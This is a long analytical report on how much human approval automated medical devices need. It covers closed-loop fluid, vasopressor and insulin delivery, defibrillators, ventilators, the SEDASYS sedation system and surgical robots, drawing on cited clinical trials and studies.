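The FDA uses "entrance criteria" to mean the information a device needs before it starts automatic control, and "exit criteria" to mean the information it gives the user when automatic control ends. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the device should show the user why the mode changed, how much drug it has delivered, and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user for any treatment they gave in the meantime.

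### How a sensor fault becomes a wrong dose

Suppose the sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50.

| | Sensor reading | True glucose | What the pump does |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 160 | 110 | Gives one extra unit |
| A few hours later | 110 | 60 | Nothing, because the reading is on target |

The person now has hypoglycaemia, but the screen shows an ideal reading. A consultative pump would have displayed 160 and suggested one unit, which is the right dose for that reading, so most people would have accepted it. To notice the fault, the user would need a finger-prick test, or symptoms such as sweating and shaking. A graph of insulin delivery might also help if it showed a rise with no meal to explain it.

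In anaesthesia, a fault can also make the device treat the wrong problem. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) describes a hypothetical ventilator that adjusts a patient's breathing to keep exhaled carbon dioxide on target. A misplaced breathing tube or a disconnected hose also changes the carbon dioxide reading, but the ventilator can't correct either fault by adjusting the patient's breathing, because the tube or hose itself has to be fixed.

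Even with a perfect sensor, a loop can hide that a patient is getting worse. Suppose a patient on the norepinephrine pump starts bleeding internally, and the pump keeps the blood pressure at 65 by raising the dose from 8 to 12 and then to 20 micrograms a minute. With a fixed dose, the falling pressure would have set off an alarm. With a consultative pump, the nurse would have had to approve each increase and might have wondered why the patient needed so many, even if each dose was right. An autonomous pump could provide some of the same protection with an alarm for a rapidly rising dose.

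### Fluids with and without approval

During major surgery, anaesthetists often give fluid in small, quick doses called boluses. If the heart is underfilled, a bolus increases the stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat. Otherwise, the fluid does little good and may cause swelling. Anaesthetists commonly judge whether the heart is underfilled by measuring how much the stroke volume varies as the ventilator inflates the lungs. Variation of about 12% or less suggests the patient does not need more fluid.

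Fluid management comes closest to allowing a comparison of advisory and closed-loop modes, because the Acumen advisory software was developed from algorithms for a closed-loop system. *Assisted Fluid Management Software Guidance for Intraoperative Fluid Administration* (Maheshwari, Malhotra and Bao, 2021) reports a manufacturer-funded test of the software in 330 patients at nine US hospitals. *Closed-loop assisted versus manual goal-directed fluid therapy during high-risk abdominal surgery* (Rinehart, Lilot and colleagues, 2015) used an earlier, closed-loop version of the algorithm, which gave each bolus automatically while an anaesthetist watched.

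| | Software suggests, clinician decides | Closed loop, clinician can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 307 | 25 |
| Boluses refused or stopped | 1,209 of 2,550 suggestions (47%) | 34 |
| Share of boluses that raised stroke volume as intended | 66% of recommended boluses | 64% (137 of 214) |
| Time with stroke volume variation of 12% or less | 73% | 95% |

The boluses clinicians accepted succeeded at nearly the same rate as those from the closed loop, though they should have succeeded more often if clinicians had mostly refused the useless suggestions. Patients in the consultative study also spent much less time on target, probably in part because so many suggestions went unused. Maheshwari and colleagues note that an earlier study in which clinicians followed most of the prompts reached 92%. The studies involved different patients and fluids, so the comparison is only suggestive,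 but it gives no sign that approval improved the choice of boluses.

The reasons for refusing support the same conclusion. The most common, at 41%, was that the patient's blood pressure was normal. Yet Maheshwari and colleagues point out that patients can lose up to 20% of their blood before the pressure falls, so normal pressure is weak evidence that a patient doesn't need fluid. Only about 5% of the reasons were doubts about the recommendation or the pressure signal, and another 4% were that the clinician was busy.

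Of the boluses the software recommended, 66% had the intended effect, compared with 41% of those that clinicians started on their own initiative. But clinicians gave their own boluses when the software was not suggesting one, and some of those patients may have been bleeding. It is also hard to say how much the refusals mattered, because there is only weak evidence that fluid management based on stroke volume improves patients' recovery.

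Another study better supports requiring human approval. In *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, Gricourt, Prin Derre and colleagues (2022) connected a closed-loop system to a pump but had a senior anaesthetist check every bolus. The anaesthetists accepted 165 of 205 boluses, or 80%. Of the 40 they refused, 26 were based on invalid readings, caused by an irregular heartbeat, a poor signal or interference from the surgery. They refused the other 14 because they disagreed with the system about what valid readings meant.

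The errors behind those 26 refusals are the kind that a person in the room can catch and a closed loop may miss. For example, anyone looking can see that a strange pressure trace comes from a surgeon leaning on the patient's arm. The potential harm was limited, though, because each bolus was only 100 mL, so 26 of them come to about 140 mL per patient. An anaesthetist supervising an autonomous system could also have stopped many of them, as happened with 34 boluses in Rinehart and colleagues' study. The detection rate is unknown because nobody counted the boluses that anaesthetists accepted despite invalid readings.

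Gricourt and colleagues stopped the study early because they had required at least 95% agreement in 17 of the first 19 patients and got it in only 11. They concluded that the system can't replace the anaesthetist. In doing so, they treated every disagreement as the machine's mistake, although they also cite evidence that doctors are right only about half the time when they predict whether a patient will respond to fluid.

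Rinehart and colleagues used a compromise that seems sensible, letting the closed loop give at most 500 mL, or five boluses, before the anaesthetist had to authorise more. The system also sounded a signal at each bolus and warned the anaesthetist if the pressure line seemed damped. The closed-loop patients spent more time on target than similar patients whose anaesthetists followed the same kind of protocol by hand (95% against 87%), with about the same amount of fluid. The study was not randomised, and length of stay and complications did not differ.

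Clinicians may accept more suggestions as they get used to the software. *Behind the learning curve* describes 59 cancer surgery patients who received 404 fluid challenges. Over time, clinicians started fewer boluses themselves and gave more of those the software suggested, and the suggested boluses also worked better. The rise in acceptance could reflect learning or automation bias, but the improvement in results makes learning more likely.

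Another weakness of trials of advice is that clinicians may not follow it. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues tested a monitor that predicts low blood pressure (*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*) and found no significant difference in kidney injury or overall complications. But they had no data on whether clinicians had followed the protocol, so the advice may have been useless or ignored.

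A much larger trial of the Acumen software enrolled 2,007 patients and had a completion date of March 2026, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Fluid Administration Using an AFM System for Goal Directed Fluid Therapy*. The trial's main outcome is major complications after surgery, which matter far more to patients than stroke volume. But the control group receives each hospital's usual care, so the trial can't show how a closed loop would compare with the same software when a clinician must approve its recommendations.

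### Insulin: advice, meal entries and full automation

An automatic pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Nobody could approve all of them, especially while asleep. Approval is practical only for less frequent decisions, such as changing the settings of an ordinary pump.

Nimri and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of advice in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system in youths with type 1 diabetes*. They randomly assigned 108 people aged 10 to 21 to have their pump settings adjusted every three weeks, either by specialist doctors or by software whose advice doctors reviewed. After six months, glucose was in range 50% of the time with the software and 52% with the doctors alone, which met the trial's definition of "no worse". The software could save specialists time.

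Automatic insulin pumps have done better. Most are hybrid systems, which adjust the background insulin and make small corrections between meals autonomously. The user must enter the carbohydrates in each meal and usually approves the dose for it.

| Trial | What users told the pump about meals | Time in range, automatic system | Time in range, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2019), type 1 | Carbohydrates | 71% | 59% |
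| Russell and colleagues (2022), type 1 | Usual, smaller or larger meal | 65% | 54% |
| Boughton and colleagues (2023), type 1 | Nothing | 50% | 36% |
| Daly and colleagues (2023), type 2 | Nothing | 66% | 32% |

Brown and colleagues' *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* had 168 participants. The automatic system improved glucose control and also reduced the time in hypoglycaemia (below 70 mg/dL) by about 0.9 percentage points, or 13 minutes a day.

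The result on hypoglycaemia was less clear in the 13-week trial reported in Russell and colleagues' *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*. There were 17.7 severe episodes per 100 person-years with the automatic system and 10.8 with standard care. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too short to rule out a real increase.

The two trials without meal entries, both from Cambridge, had only 26 participants each. Neither found a clear difference in time with low glucose. The type 1 participants started with poor control, so their 50% is not evidence of worse performance than the 71% in Brown and colleagues' trial. The gains over the comparison groups are similar.

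A better comparison varies the meal entries while keeping the pump the same, as in *Simplified Meal Announcement Versus Precise Carbohydrate Counting in Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes* (Petrovski et al., 2023). All 34 participants used the same automatic pump for 12 weeks. Glucose was in the target range 80% of the time for those who counted carbohydrates and 74% for those who chose from preset meal sizes.

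The difference of about seven points, or more than an hour and a half a day, arises because the user can tell the pump about a meal before the sensor can detect its effect. Glucose starts to rise within minutes of a meal, but injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so a pump that waits for the rise always responds late. If the user enters the meal beforehand, the pump can deliver insulin sooner. This is the most useful kind of human input, and it is quite different from approving a number that the device has already calculated.

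Entering carbohydrates by hand also creates an opportunity for error. If someone enters 60 grams and then skips the meal, the pump delivers insulin for food they never eat. Simpler entries might suit people who often forget or miscount, even if careful counting works slightly better on average.

I know of no trial that compared an automatic insulin pump with an otherwise identical one that waited for the user to approve each correction. The automatic pump would probably do better at night, because the other pump's suggestions would wait until the user woke up. During the day, a user who felt shaky could refuse a correction based on a false high reading, but they would have to respond to the pump constantly.

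### Defibrillators: who delivers the shock

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock is the main way to restore a normal rhythm. An automated external defibrillator analyses the rhythm through pads on the chest. A semi-automatic model delivers the shock only when the rescuer presses a button, while a fully automatic model warns everyone to stand clear and then delivers it without a button press.

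The rescuer's press is a confirmation step that protects the people around the patient, because the rescuer can see whether anyone is touching the patient. But the rescuer can't check whether the device has read the heart rhythm correctly, since most bystanders can't read a heart trace and many of these devices don't display one.

Even that protection is uncertain. The *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines for Resuscitation 2010* (Deakin and colleagues) cite a study with a training dummy in which untrained nursing students made fewer safety errors with a fully automatic defibrillator than with a semi-automatic one. In a second simulation, with untrained members of the public, fully automatic models were no less safe than semi-automatic ones. The guidelines report no human data on whether these results apply to real emergencies. A plausible explanation for the results is that rescuers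 can move away from the patient when they don't have to stay close to find and press a button.

Confirmation can also delay the shock. Without chest compressions, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points for each minute before the shock, so a five-second hesitation would lower it by less than one point. The loss may be greater if rescuers have stopped compressions while they wait. Cheskes and colleagues (2011), in *Perishock Pause*, studied 815 cardiac arrests and found that the odds of survival were 18% lower for every additional five seconds of pause before the shock. That would reduce a 25% chance of survival to about 21%. The benefit of removing confirmation is probably smaller, because longer pauses may partly reflect more difficult cases and a fully automatic model also needs a few seconds for its warning.

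A more serious failure occurs when the rescuer never delivers the shock because they panic, don't hear the instruction or are afraid to press the button. Full automation prevents this. If the device fails to recognise a rhythm that needs a shock, a fully automatic model won't deliver one, and the rescuer can't deliver one with a semi-automatic model either, because its button works only when the device has advised a shock.

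For untrained rescuers, the button seems to add mostly delay. Trained crews have more reason to control the timing, for example while moving a patient or working in a cramped ambulance.

### A shock the patient can withhold

A wearable defibrillator delivers a shock unless the patient stops it, rather than waiting for someone to confirm it. It is a vest for people at temporary risk of a lethal heart rhythm, often after a heart attack. If it detects such a rhythm, it vibrates and sounds an alarm. A conscious patient can hold down a pair of buttons to withhold the shock. If the patient faints and lets go, the vest delivers it.

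This is a veto, so the vest counts as autonomous because it delivers the shock if the person does nothing. The veto is well designed because a person who can respond to the alarm is almost certainly not in ventricular fibrillation, which causes unconsciousness within seconds. A response therefore gives the vest information that its electrodes don't have, and an unconscious patient who can't respond correctly receives the shock. If the vest required confirmation instead, the patients who most needed the shock would be unable to ask for it.

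The largest trial is Olgin and colleagues' *Wearable Cardioverter–Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (2018), with 2,302 patients. Among the 1,524 assigned to the vest, 20 received an appropriate shock and nine an inappropriate one. Letting patients veto a shock therefore did not prevent every inappropriate one, perhaps because some patients were asleep, confused or too slow to find the buttons.

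Sudden deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, the main outcome, were not significantly less common with the vest (1.6% against 2.4%), partly because patients often took it off. Of the 48 people in the vest group who died, only 12 were wearing it at the time. False alarms and discomfort can reduce the benefit of such a device more than a badly placed button can, because they can lead patients to stop wearing it.

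### Blood pressure, anaesthesia and ventilation

Nearly all the evidence on these treatments compares automatic control with manual control. Automatic control usually keeps patients closer to the target, but it is much less certain that they recover better.

Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pooled six trials of closed-loop blood pressure control, with 215 patients in total. The risk of a major adverse event was 27% lower with the closed loop, but the data are compatible with anything from an 85% reduction to more than three times the risk. The total dose of norepinephrine did not clearly differ, which suggests the better control came from adjusting the drug at the right moments, as in Rinehart and colleagues' fluid study.

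One of the six trials found a large practical difference. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* reports that patients recovering from septic shock came off norepinephrine after a median of 28.5 hours with a closed loop, compared with 57.5 hours when clinicians set the dose. The trial had only 39 patients. A busy clinician has a reason to raise the dose when the pressure is low, but less reason to lower it when everything looks fine. A consultative pump could also help by suggesting reductions, and a slow response from the nurse would do little immediate harm, but nobody has tested this.

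In *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management*, patients who received automatic norepinephrine and computer-advised fluids had less hypotension than patients managed manually. Everyone in the computer-assisted group received both, so the trial can't show whether the automation or the advice was responsible for the difference.

Automatic anaesthesia systems adjust drugs such as propofol according to a score calculated from the brain's electrical activity. Seger and Cannesson describe a trial at several hospitals in which a closed-loop system controlled this score and the heart rate more tightly than anaesthetists did. Results differed significantly between hospitals when anaesthetists were in control, but hardly at all when the system was. This consistency might matter more than the better average, because patients can't choose which anaesthetist is on duty.

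In a meta-analysis of 12 trials with 1,284 patients (Pasin and colleagues, 2017), closed-loop systems kept the depth of anaesthesia closer to the target, used less sedative and shortened recovery, though only by about a minute on average. Better control of the depth score benefits patients only if the score reflects the actual depth of anaesthesia. A muscle-relaxing drug or electrical interference from surgical instruments can change the score without changing how deeply the patient is asleep.

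The same issue is more dangerous in ventilators. Many closed-loop systems aim for a target level of oxygen or carbon dioxide in the blood. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* warns that reaching a carbon dioxide target may require breaths so large or forceful that they injure the lungs. A system could therefore meet its target exactly while harming the patient. For this reason, many modern systems have hard limits on the volume and pressure of each breath.

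The best-supported use is probably oxygen for premature babies, who can suffer brain damage from too little and eye damage from too much. Their oxygen levels change so often that a nurse would have to adjust the supply all day. Automatic control matched or beat manual control in every study listed in that review, though each had only 6 to 14 patients. A later Cochrane review by Stafford and colleagues (2023), *Automated oxygen delivery for preterm infants with respiratory dysfunction*, found that automatic control increased the share of time babies spent in the target oxygen range by about 13 percentage points. The review could not establish whether it reduced deaths or lasting injuries.

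In automatic weaning, the ventilator gradually reduces its support as the patient recovers. Rose and colleagues (2014) reviewed 21 trials with 1,676 participants in *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*. Weaning took about 30% less time with automatic systems, and stays in intensive care were about 8% shorter, but deaths did not clearly differ. The results varied a lot between trials, probably because some hospitals were already good at weaning patients by hand.

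None of these reviews shows what a confirmation step would change. I expect it would remove most of the benefit of automatic oxygen control for a premature baby, since approving each change would take a nurse about as much work as adjusting the oxygen by hand. I expect it would be more useful before a breathing tube is removed, because a clinician has time to check whether the patient can cough and stay awake, and a wrong decision could cause an emergency.

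### SEDASYS

The best-known commercial attempt to automate sedation is SEDASYS, a Johnson & Johnson machine that gave propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. Propofol takes effect and wears off quickly, but slightly too much can stop a patient's breathing. In the United States, an anaesthesia professional usually gives it, but SEDASYS was meant to let the doctor and nurse performing the examination do so instead.

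A clinician chose the dose and had to request any increase, but the machine reduced or stopped the drug by itself if the patient's oxygen level or breathing dropped. It also regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and blocked dose increases if the patient did not respond. Only increases, which could stop the patient's breathing, needed approval, so protective reductions were never delayed. This seems better than requiring approval for both or for neither.

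*Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy* (Pambianco and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of SEDASYS with 1,000 patients. Patients sedated with the machine had less severe drops in oxygen and recovered faster than patients given the usual sedatives by the same kind of team. The trial did not compare SEDASYS with propofol given by an anaesthetist, the service it could have replaced.

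The FDA refused to approve Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's sedation machine, in 2010. It approved the machine in 2013, but only for use in healthy adults with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed the machine. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because of poor sales.

This does not show that automatic sedation is unsafe. SEDASYS provided only light to moderate sedation, while many American patients and doctors had become used to deeper sedation. Hospitals also saved less money if they still needed an anaesthesia professional nearby. That backup may be good for safety, but it can remove the financial reason for buying the machine. In 2020, according to Seger and Cannesson, no fully automatic anaesthesia system had approval for commercial use in the United States, although some were in use elsewhere.

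### Handing control back

A device that controls treatment automatically tends to stop when it can no longer keep the patient stable, which is also when a person will find it hardest to take over. Suppose the norepinephrine pump has an upper limit of 30 micrograms a minute. Over 40 minutes, it raises the bleeding patient's dose from 8 to 30 while the blood pressure stays at 65. Once the dose reaches the limit, the pressure starts to fall and an alarm sounds. The nurse, who hasn't followed the previous 40 minutes, now has very little time to treat a patient on nearly four times the original dose.

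With manual control, the nurse would have noticed the problem much earlier, perhaps at 12 micrograms. An autonomous pump could warn the nurse at the same point and show how the dose had risen. The FDA recommends that devices warn users when the device is approaching its safe operating limits. It is hard to make the warning early enough to help without triggering it for every patient who briefly needs more of the drug.

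Early hybrid insulin pumps handed control back to the user too often. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first to go on sale, could leave automatic mode if the sensor reading stayed above 300 mg/dL for an hour, or if the pump had been delivering its maximum or minimum for too long. It also required repeated finger-prick tests to calibrate the sensor. A teenager who underestimated the carbohydrates in a pizza could therefore lose automatic control during the high glucose that followed, and have to answer several alarms to restore it, possibly during the night.

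Many users of hybrid closed-loop insulin systems stopped using automatic mode. Berget and colleagues (2020) followed 92 children and young adults in *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world*. Time in automatic mode fell from 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth, and 30% stopped using it altogether. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019), Lal and colleagues found that about a third of users had stopped within a year, most often because of problems with the sensor.

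Each exit from automatic mode had a safety reason, since a long period at maximum delivery could mean that the sensor was wrong or the tubing had come loose. But if the alarms drive someone back to manual control, that person loses the protection of automatic mode all day because of a check that was needed only occasionally. In Brown and colleagues' trial, which used a different pump with a sensor that needed no routine calibration, half the participants spent at least 90% of their time in automatic mode. Frequent handovers were therefore mostly a design problem and not necessarily a sign of careless users, although people in trials also get more support than ordinary users.

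When a device loses its sensor signal, the right fallback depends on the treatment. A norepinephrine pump that loses its pressure signal should usually keep to a fixed rate, because stopping the drug could make the patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes. If an insulin pump loses its sensor signal just after raising the dose, it should return to the background rate, because continuing at the high rate could cause severe hypoglycaemia. Pausing insulin for an hour would usually do little harm, but several hours without it can be dangerous in type 1 diabetes.

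A fallback also has to remain safe until someone arrives. If the nurse needs five minutes to reach the bed and understand the situation, a fixed dose that is safe for only two minutes is inadequate. The short trials pooled by Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues offer little evidence about how well a nurse would take over after a week in which the pump had never needed intervention.

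## Surgical robots: what the surgeon approves and can stop

A surgeon may have less than a second to stop a cutting robot, whereas a nurse who takes over from a blood pressure pump usually has minutes to work out what is wrong. Because the surgeon has so little time and removed tissue cannot be put back, much of the checking in robotic surgery has to happen before the tool moves. The amount of checking depends on the robot, because most surgical robots never determine their own movements.

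### Four ways to share an operation

In teleoperation, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles. The robot copies the movements with instruments inside the patient, so the surgeon has no proposed action to confirm. The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, works this way.

Other systems leave the tool in the surgeon's hand but stop it at a boundary. Before the operation, someone marks on a scan where cutting is safe, and the computer turns off the tool's power if the tool leaves that region. This resembles a hard limit on an infusion pump, because the machine checks what the person does.

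In a third arrangement, the surgeon approves a complete plan (consultative planning), and the robot carries it out by itself while the surgeon watches and can stop it (supervised autonomy). Some research robots work out their movements from camera images as they go, and the operator may approve very little in advance.

| Arrangement | What the surgeon approves | When | How the surgeon intervenes |
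|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Nothing separately, because the surgeon makes every movement | Not applicable | Stops moving, and the robot stops almost at once |
| Boundary | The region where the tool may cut | Before cutting | Already controls the tool, and can switch the boundary off |
| Approved plan | The plan and its alignment with the patient | Before cutting | Releases a pedal or presses stop, typically after about a second |
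| Research robot | A plan, a task or only the start | Before the task | Stops or corrects the robot, after a second or more |

One machine can combine several of these. A robot might copy the surgeon's hands with two arms while a third moves the camera automatically.

### What the FDA has cleared

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots in the FDA's records from 2015 to 2023. It graded them on a scale much like the six-level one for medical robots, but starting at Level 1. Forty-two robots (86%) were at Level 1, where the surgeon is in continuous control. Four were at Level 2, three were at Level 3, and none were higher.

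| Robot | Level | What it does automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera, for example by following the surgeon's eyes |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes set movements that help guide instruments through blood vessels |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements in a handheld tool for knee replacement |
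| Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide |
| TSolution One | 3 | Plans and mills the bone for hip and knee replacements |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Identifies and harvests hair follicles for transplants |

A robot's level does not indicate how dangerous it is. AquaBeam destroys tissue by itself but ranks below Mona Lisa, which positions a needle guide, because Level 3 depends on whether the robot generates a strategy for the individual patient. Lee and colleagues note that risk depends on the procedure.

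With all seven robots above Level 1, the surgeon reviews the automatic actions or strategies and decides which to use. Lee and colleagues think this oversight may be adequate for today's robots but not for more autonomous ones. Only 19 of the 49 robots were cleared with data from tests on patients, although these included all three at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2.

Whether any surgical robots count as Level 4 depends partly on who classifies them. *Surgery 4.0*, an article about the future operating theatre, assigns Level 4 to robotic bone milling, which Lee and colleagues put at Level 3. It also assigns Level 4 to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye before the laser reshapes it in a programmed sequence. Lee and colleagues' search did not cover the FDA's strictest approval route, which lasers for correcting vision go through.

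Since the search ended in December 2023, the FDA has also cleared ScoPilot, a feature of Moon Surgical's Maestro robot that moves the camera to follow the surgeon's instrument. Camera control is a sensible first task to automate because the surgeon is already watching the camera's picture, will notice immediately if it points the wrong way, and can stop cutting until the view is back. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of robotic assistants, lists a laboratory system with automatic camera control that shortened tasks by about 25%. It also reduced workload, though in a test with only ten people.

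### Tools that stop at a boundary

The most detailed experiments on surgeons and automation concern mastoidectomy, the removal of infected bone from behind the ear. The surgeon cuts with a small powered mill close to the facial nerve, a large vein and the covering of the brain. In "navigated control", cameras track the mill and a computer stops it at the edge of a region marked on the patient's scan.

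Researchers in Leipzig had 14 medical students and newly qualified doctors operate on an artificial skull, once by hand and once with navigated control. Sensors in the skull recorded injuries to the vein, the nerve and most of the other delicate structures. The participants also had to press a pedal when they heard an occasional sound, which measured how much attention they had to spare.

| | By hand | With automatic stopping |
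|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average duration | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Workload, on a scale of 0 to 20 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration, on a scale of 0 to 20 | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Response time to the sound | 1.04 seconds | 1.15 seconds |
| Correct answers to three questions about the anatomy | 1.64 | 1.0 |

All three injuries were to the large vein and would have been serious in a real patient. The difference between three injuries and none could still be due to chance. The participants' heart rates rose less with navigated control, which suggests that the protection made the work less physically stressful, even though they found it more annoying.

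The evidence on situational awareness is mixed. With navigated control, participants knew less about the anatomy of the skull in front of them, but they judged the mill's distance from each delicate structure just as well. Navigated control also made no significant difference to how well they remembered which steps they had finished or estimated how much time was left.

Much of the extra time and frustration came from false stops. The mill also stopped when, for instance, something blocked the cameras' view of it, and participants could not tell these stops from real ones without looking up from the microscope to check the navigation screen. False stops have the same drawback as false alarms on a bedside monitor, except that the surgeon can't ignore them.

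False stops are safe, but the experiment did not test the dangerous failure, in which the boundary is in the wrong place or switched off and the mill keeps running next to the nerve. Geißler, Wedekind and colleagues (2009) describe how this could happen in *Analyse seltener Fehler bei der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion im Operationssaal*. One mode stops the mill automatically and another only shows its position, but the same foot pedal runs the mill in both. A surgeon who wrongly believes that the automatic stop is on may work faster and less carefully near a nerve. In a survey of surgeons who used simpler navigation systems, about 20% showed some signs of relying on them too much.

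A boundary also protects against removing too much tissue but not against removing too little. In a simulated mastoidectomy, Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, found that automatic stopping reduced the amount of bone people removed by mistake but left clearly more infected tissue behind. Perhaps some participants took a stop as a sign that they had finished in that area. The remaining infected tissue may require another operation, so counting only injuries overstates the system's benefit.

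Experienced surgeons face these trade-offs too. Seven of them did better work with navigated control and showed less physical strain, but took longer and reported a higher workload.

In another simulation, 18 surgeons operated by hand, with navigated control, and with a less automated system that supplied distance information but left the decision to stop to the surgeon. The less automated system had the same benefits for safety and physical strain as navigated control, with less effect on duration, workload and situational awareness. Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017), in *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, found a similar pattern across the literature. Systems that only inform the surgeon seem to shorten operations and reduce workload, whereas those that intervene can lengthen operations and increase workload.

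This favours informing the surgeon over intervening for most of an operation. But experiments with 7 to 18 people can't show a difference in rare injuries, and a warning works only if the surgeon reacts in time. A system could display the distance to the nerve throughout and stop the mill only when it is within a millimetre of the nerve.

Learning with the automatic stop did not seem to harm trainees' skills. The Leipzig team had 21 medical students practise five mastoidectomies, with about half of the students using navigated control, and then tested everyone without it. No one in either group injured a delicate structure in the final test, and both groups improved by similar amounts. One reason may be that the students still held the mill and decided where to cut. A trainee who only watches a robot cut would get much less practice.

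### How a robot mills bone

Bone suits autonomous cutting better than most tissue, because it is rigid, shows up clearly on a scan, and hardly changes shape between the scan and the operation. To replace a hip, a surgeon has to make a cavity in the thigh bone that fits the stem of the implant. A milling robot does it roughly like this:

1. **Planning.** The surgeon chooses an implant and its position on a scan of the patient's bone. The software calculates the cavity, and the surgeon corrects or approves it.
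2. **Registration.** The team fixes the leg in place and matches the plan to the actual bone. Early systems used metal pins that surgeons had put into the bone before the scan. Later ones could use points on the bone's surface instead.
3. **Verification.** The surgeon checks that positions on the screen agree with positions on the bone.
4. **Milling.** The robot cuts the cavity while the surgeon watches the tool and the monitor, ready to stop it.
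5. **Motion monitoring.** If the bone shifts, the robot stops, and the team has to register it again.
6. **Exit.** If the robot can't continue, the surgeon finishes by hand.

The surgeon can take time over the first three steps, where the errors that are hardest to catch later can occur. If the registration is off by 3 mm, the robot will cut a correctly shaped cavity 3 mm from where it should be. The screen will still show the tool on the planned path, and the motion monitor will detect nothing because the bone has not moved. The surgeon therefore needs an independent check, such as touching a recognisable point on the bone with a probe and confirming that the screen shows the same point.

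Motion monitoring doesn't depend on the surgeon's attention. A shift of a millimetre or two may be invisible under blood and irrigation fluid, so a sensor is much better at detecting it.

### The hip trial of 2003

The best-known randomised trial of robotic milling tested ROBODOC, an early hip robot that was more popular in Europe than in the United States. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, assigned 74 patients to robotic implantation and 80 to manual implantation.

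The surgeons had to abandon the robot and finish by hand in 13 of the 74 operations (18%) because the system failed. The results for the other 61 were mixed.

| | Robot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average duration | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 0.18 cm | 0.96 cm |
| Patients whose hip dislocated | 11 of 61 | 3 of 80 |
| Patients who had another operation for repeated dislocation or a severe limp | 8 of 61 | 0 of 78 |

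The robot placed the implant more accurately, but far more patients in the robot group had a dislocated hip. The comparison leaves out the 13 abandoned operations, which makes it less fair because those patients may have differed from the rest. Even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate in the robot group would still be 15%, compared with about 4% in the group operated on by hand.

Honl and colleagues attributed the dislocations to muscle damage. In every repeat operation, surgeons found a rupture in the tendon of a muscle that stabilises the hip. The robot had followed a plan for the bone, and neither the plan nor the motion monitor covered the muscle. A surgeon watching the tool could in principle have seen it damage the muscle, but would have had to stop the robot while it was correctly following the plan the surgeon had approved.

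The 18% failure rate counts failures that a person or a device noticed, and the surgeons could still complete those operations. Abandoning the robotic procedure can be a sign that the means of stopping the robot works. The rate doesn't measure how often robots carried on when they should have stopped.

Other results with ROBODOC were better. In a German series of 870 first-time hip replacements, complication rates were similar to those of conventional surgery, and no patient's thigh bone fractured during the operation. In an American comparison, there were no such fractures with the robot and three without it, but robotic operations took longer and patients lost more blood. Preventing fractures is an advantage, but it doesn't offset the dislocations in Honl and colleagues' trial. Different surgical techniques may explain why the results differ so much.

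The FDA first cleared ROBODOC's successor, TSolution One, in 2015. The hardware, software and surgical technique have changed too much for the failure rate from 2003 to predict how often surgeons abandon the robot today. Most manufacturers have kept the surgeon's hand on the tool. Orthopaedic robots made up a third of the new systems that Lee and colleagues identified, but only two robots for bone surgery got above Level 1. The newer one is TMINI, a handheld device from the company that makes TSolution One.

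### How far a tool travels before it stops

A stop control protects the patient only if the tool does little damage before it stops. If the tool moves at speed v, the surgeon takes time t to respond, and the robot then brakes with deceleration a, the tool travels

d = vt + v²/2a

At surgical speeds, a tool's stopping distance depends far more on the surgeon's response time than on the brakes. A tool moving at 5 mm per second that decelerates at 100 mm per second squared travels about 0.1 mm while braking. If the surgeon takes one second to respond, it travels 5 mm before braking starts.

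The mastoidectomy experiment provides realistic response times. Participants pressed the pedal 0.63 seconds after the sound when they had nothing else to do, and 1.10 seconds after it on average while they were milling. Taking over from automation can be slower. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, reports an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table leaves out braking, and its tool speeds and automatic stop response time are assumptions.

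| Who or what responds | Response time | Distance at 1 mm a second | At 5 mm a second | At 20 mm a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 0.05 seconds | 0.05 mm | 0.25 mm | 1 mm |
| Person waiting for a sound | 0.63 seconds | 0.6 mm | 3.1 mm | 12.6 mm |
| Person milling bone | 1.10 seconds | 1.1 mm | 5.5 mm | 22 mm |
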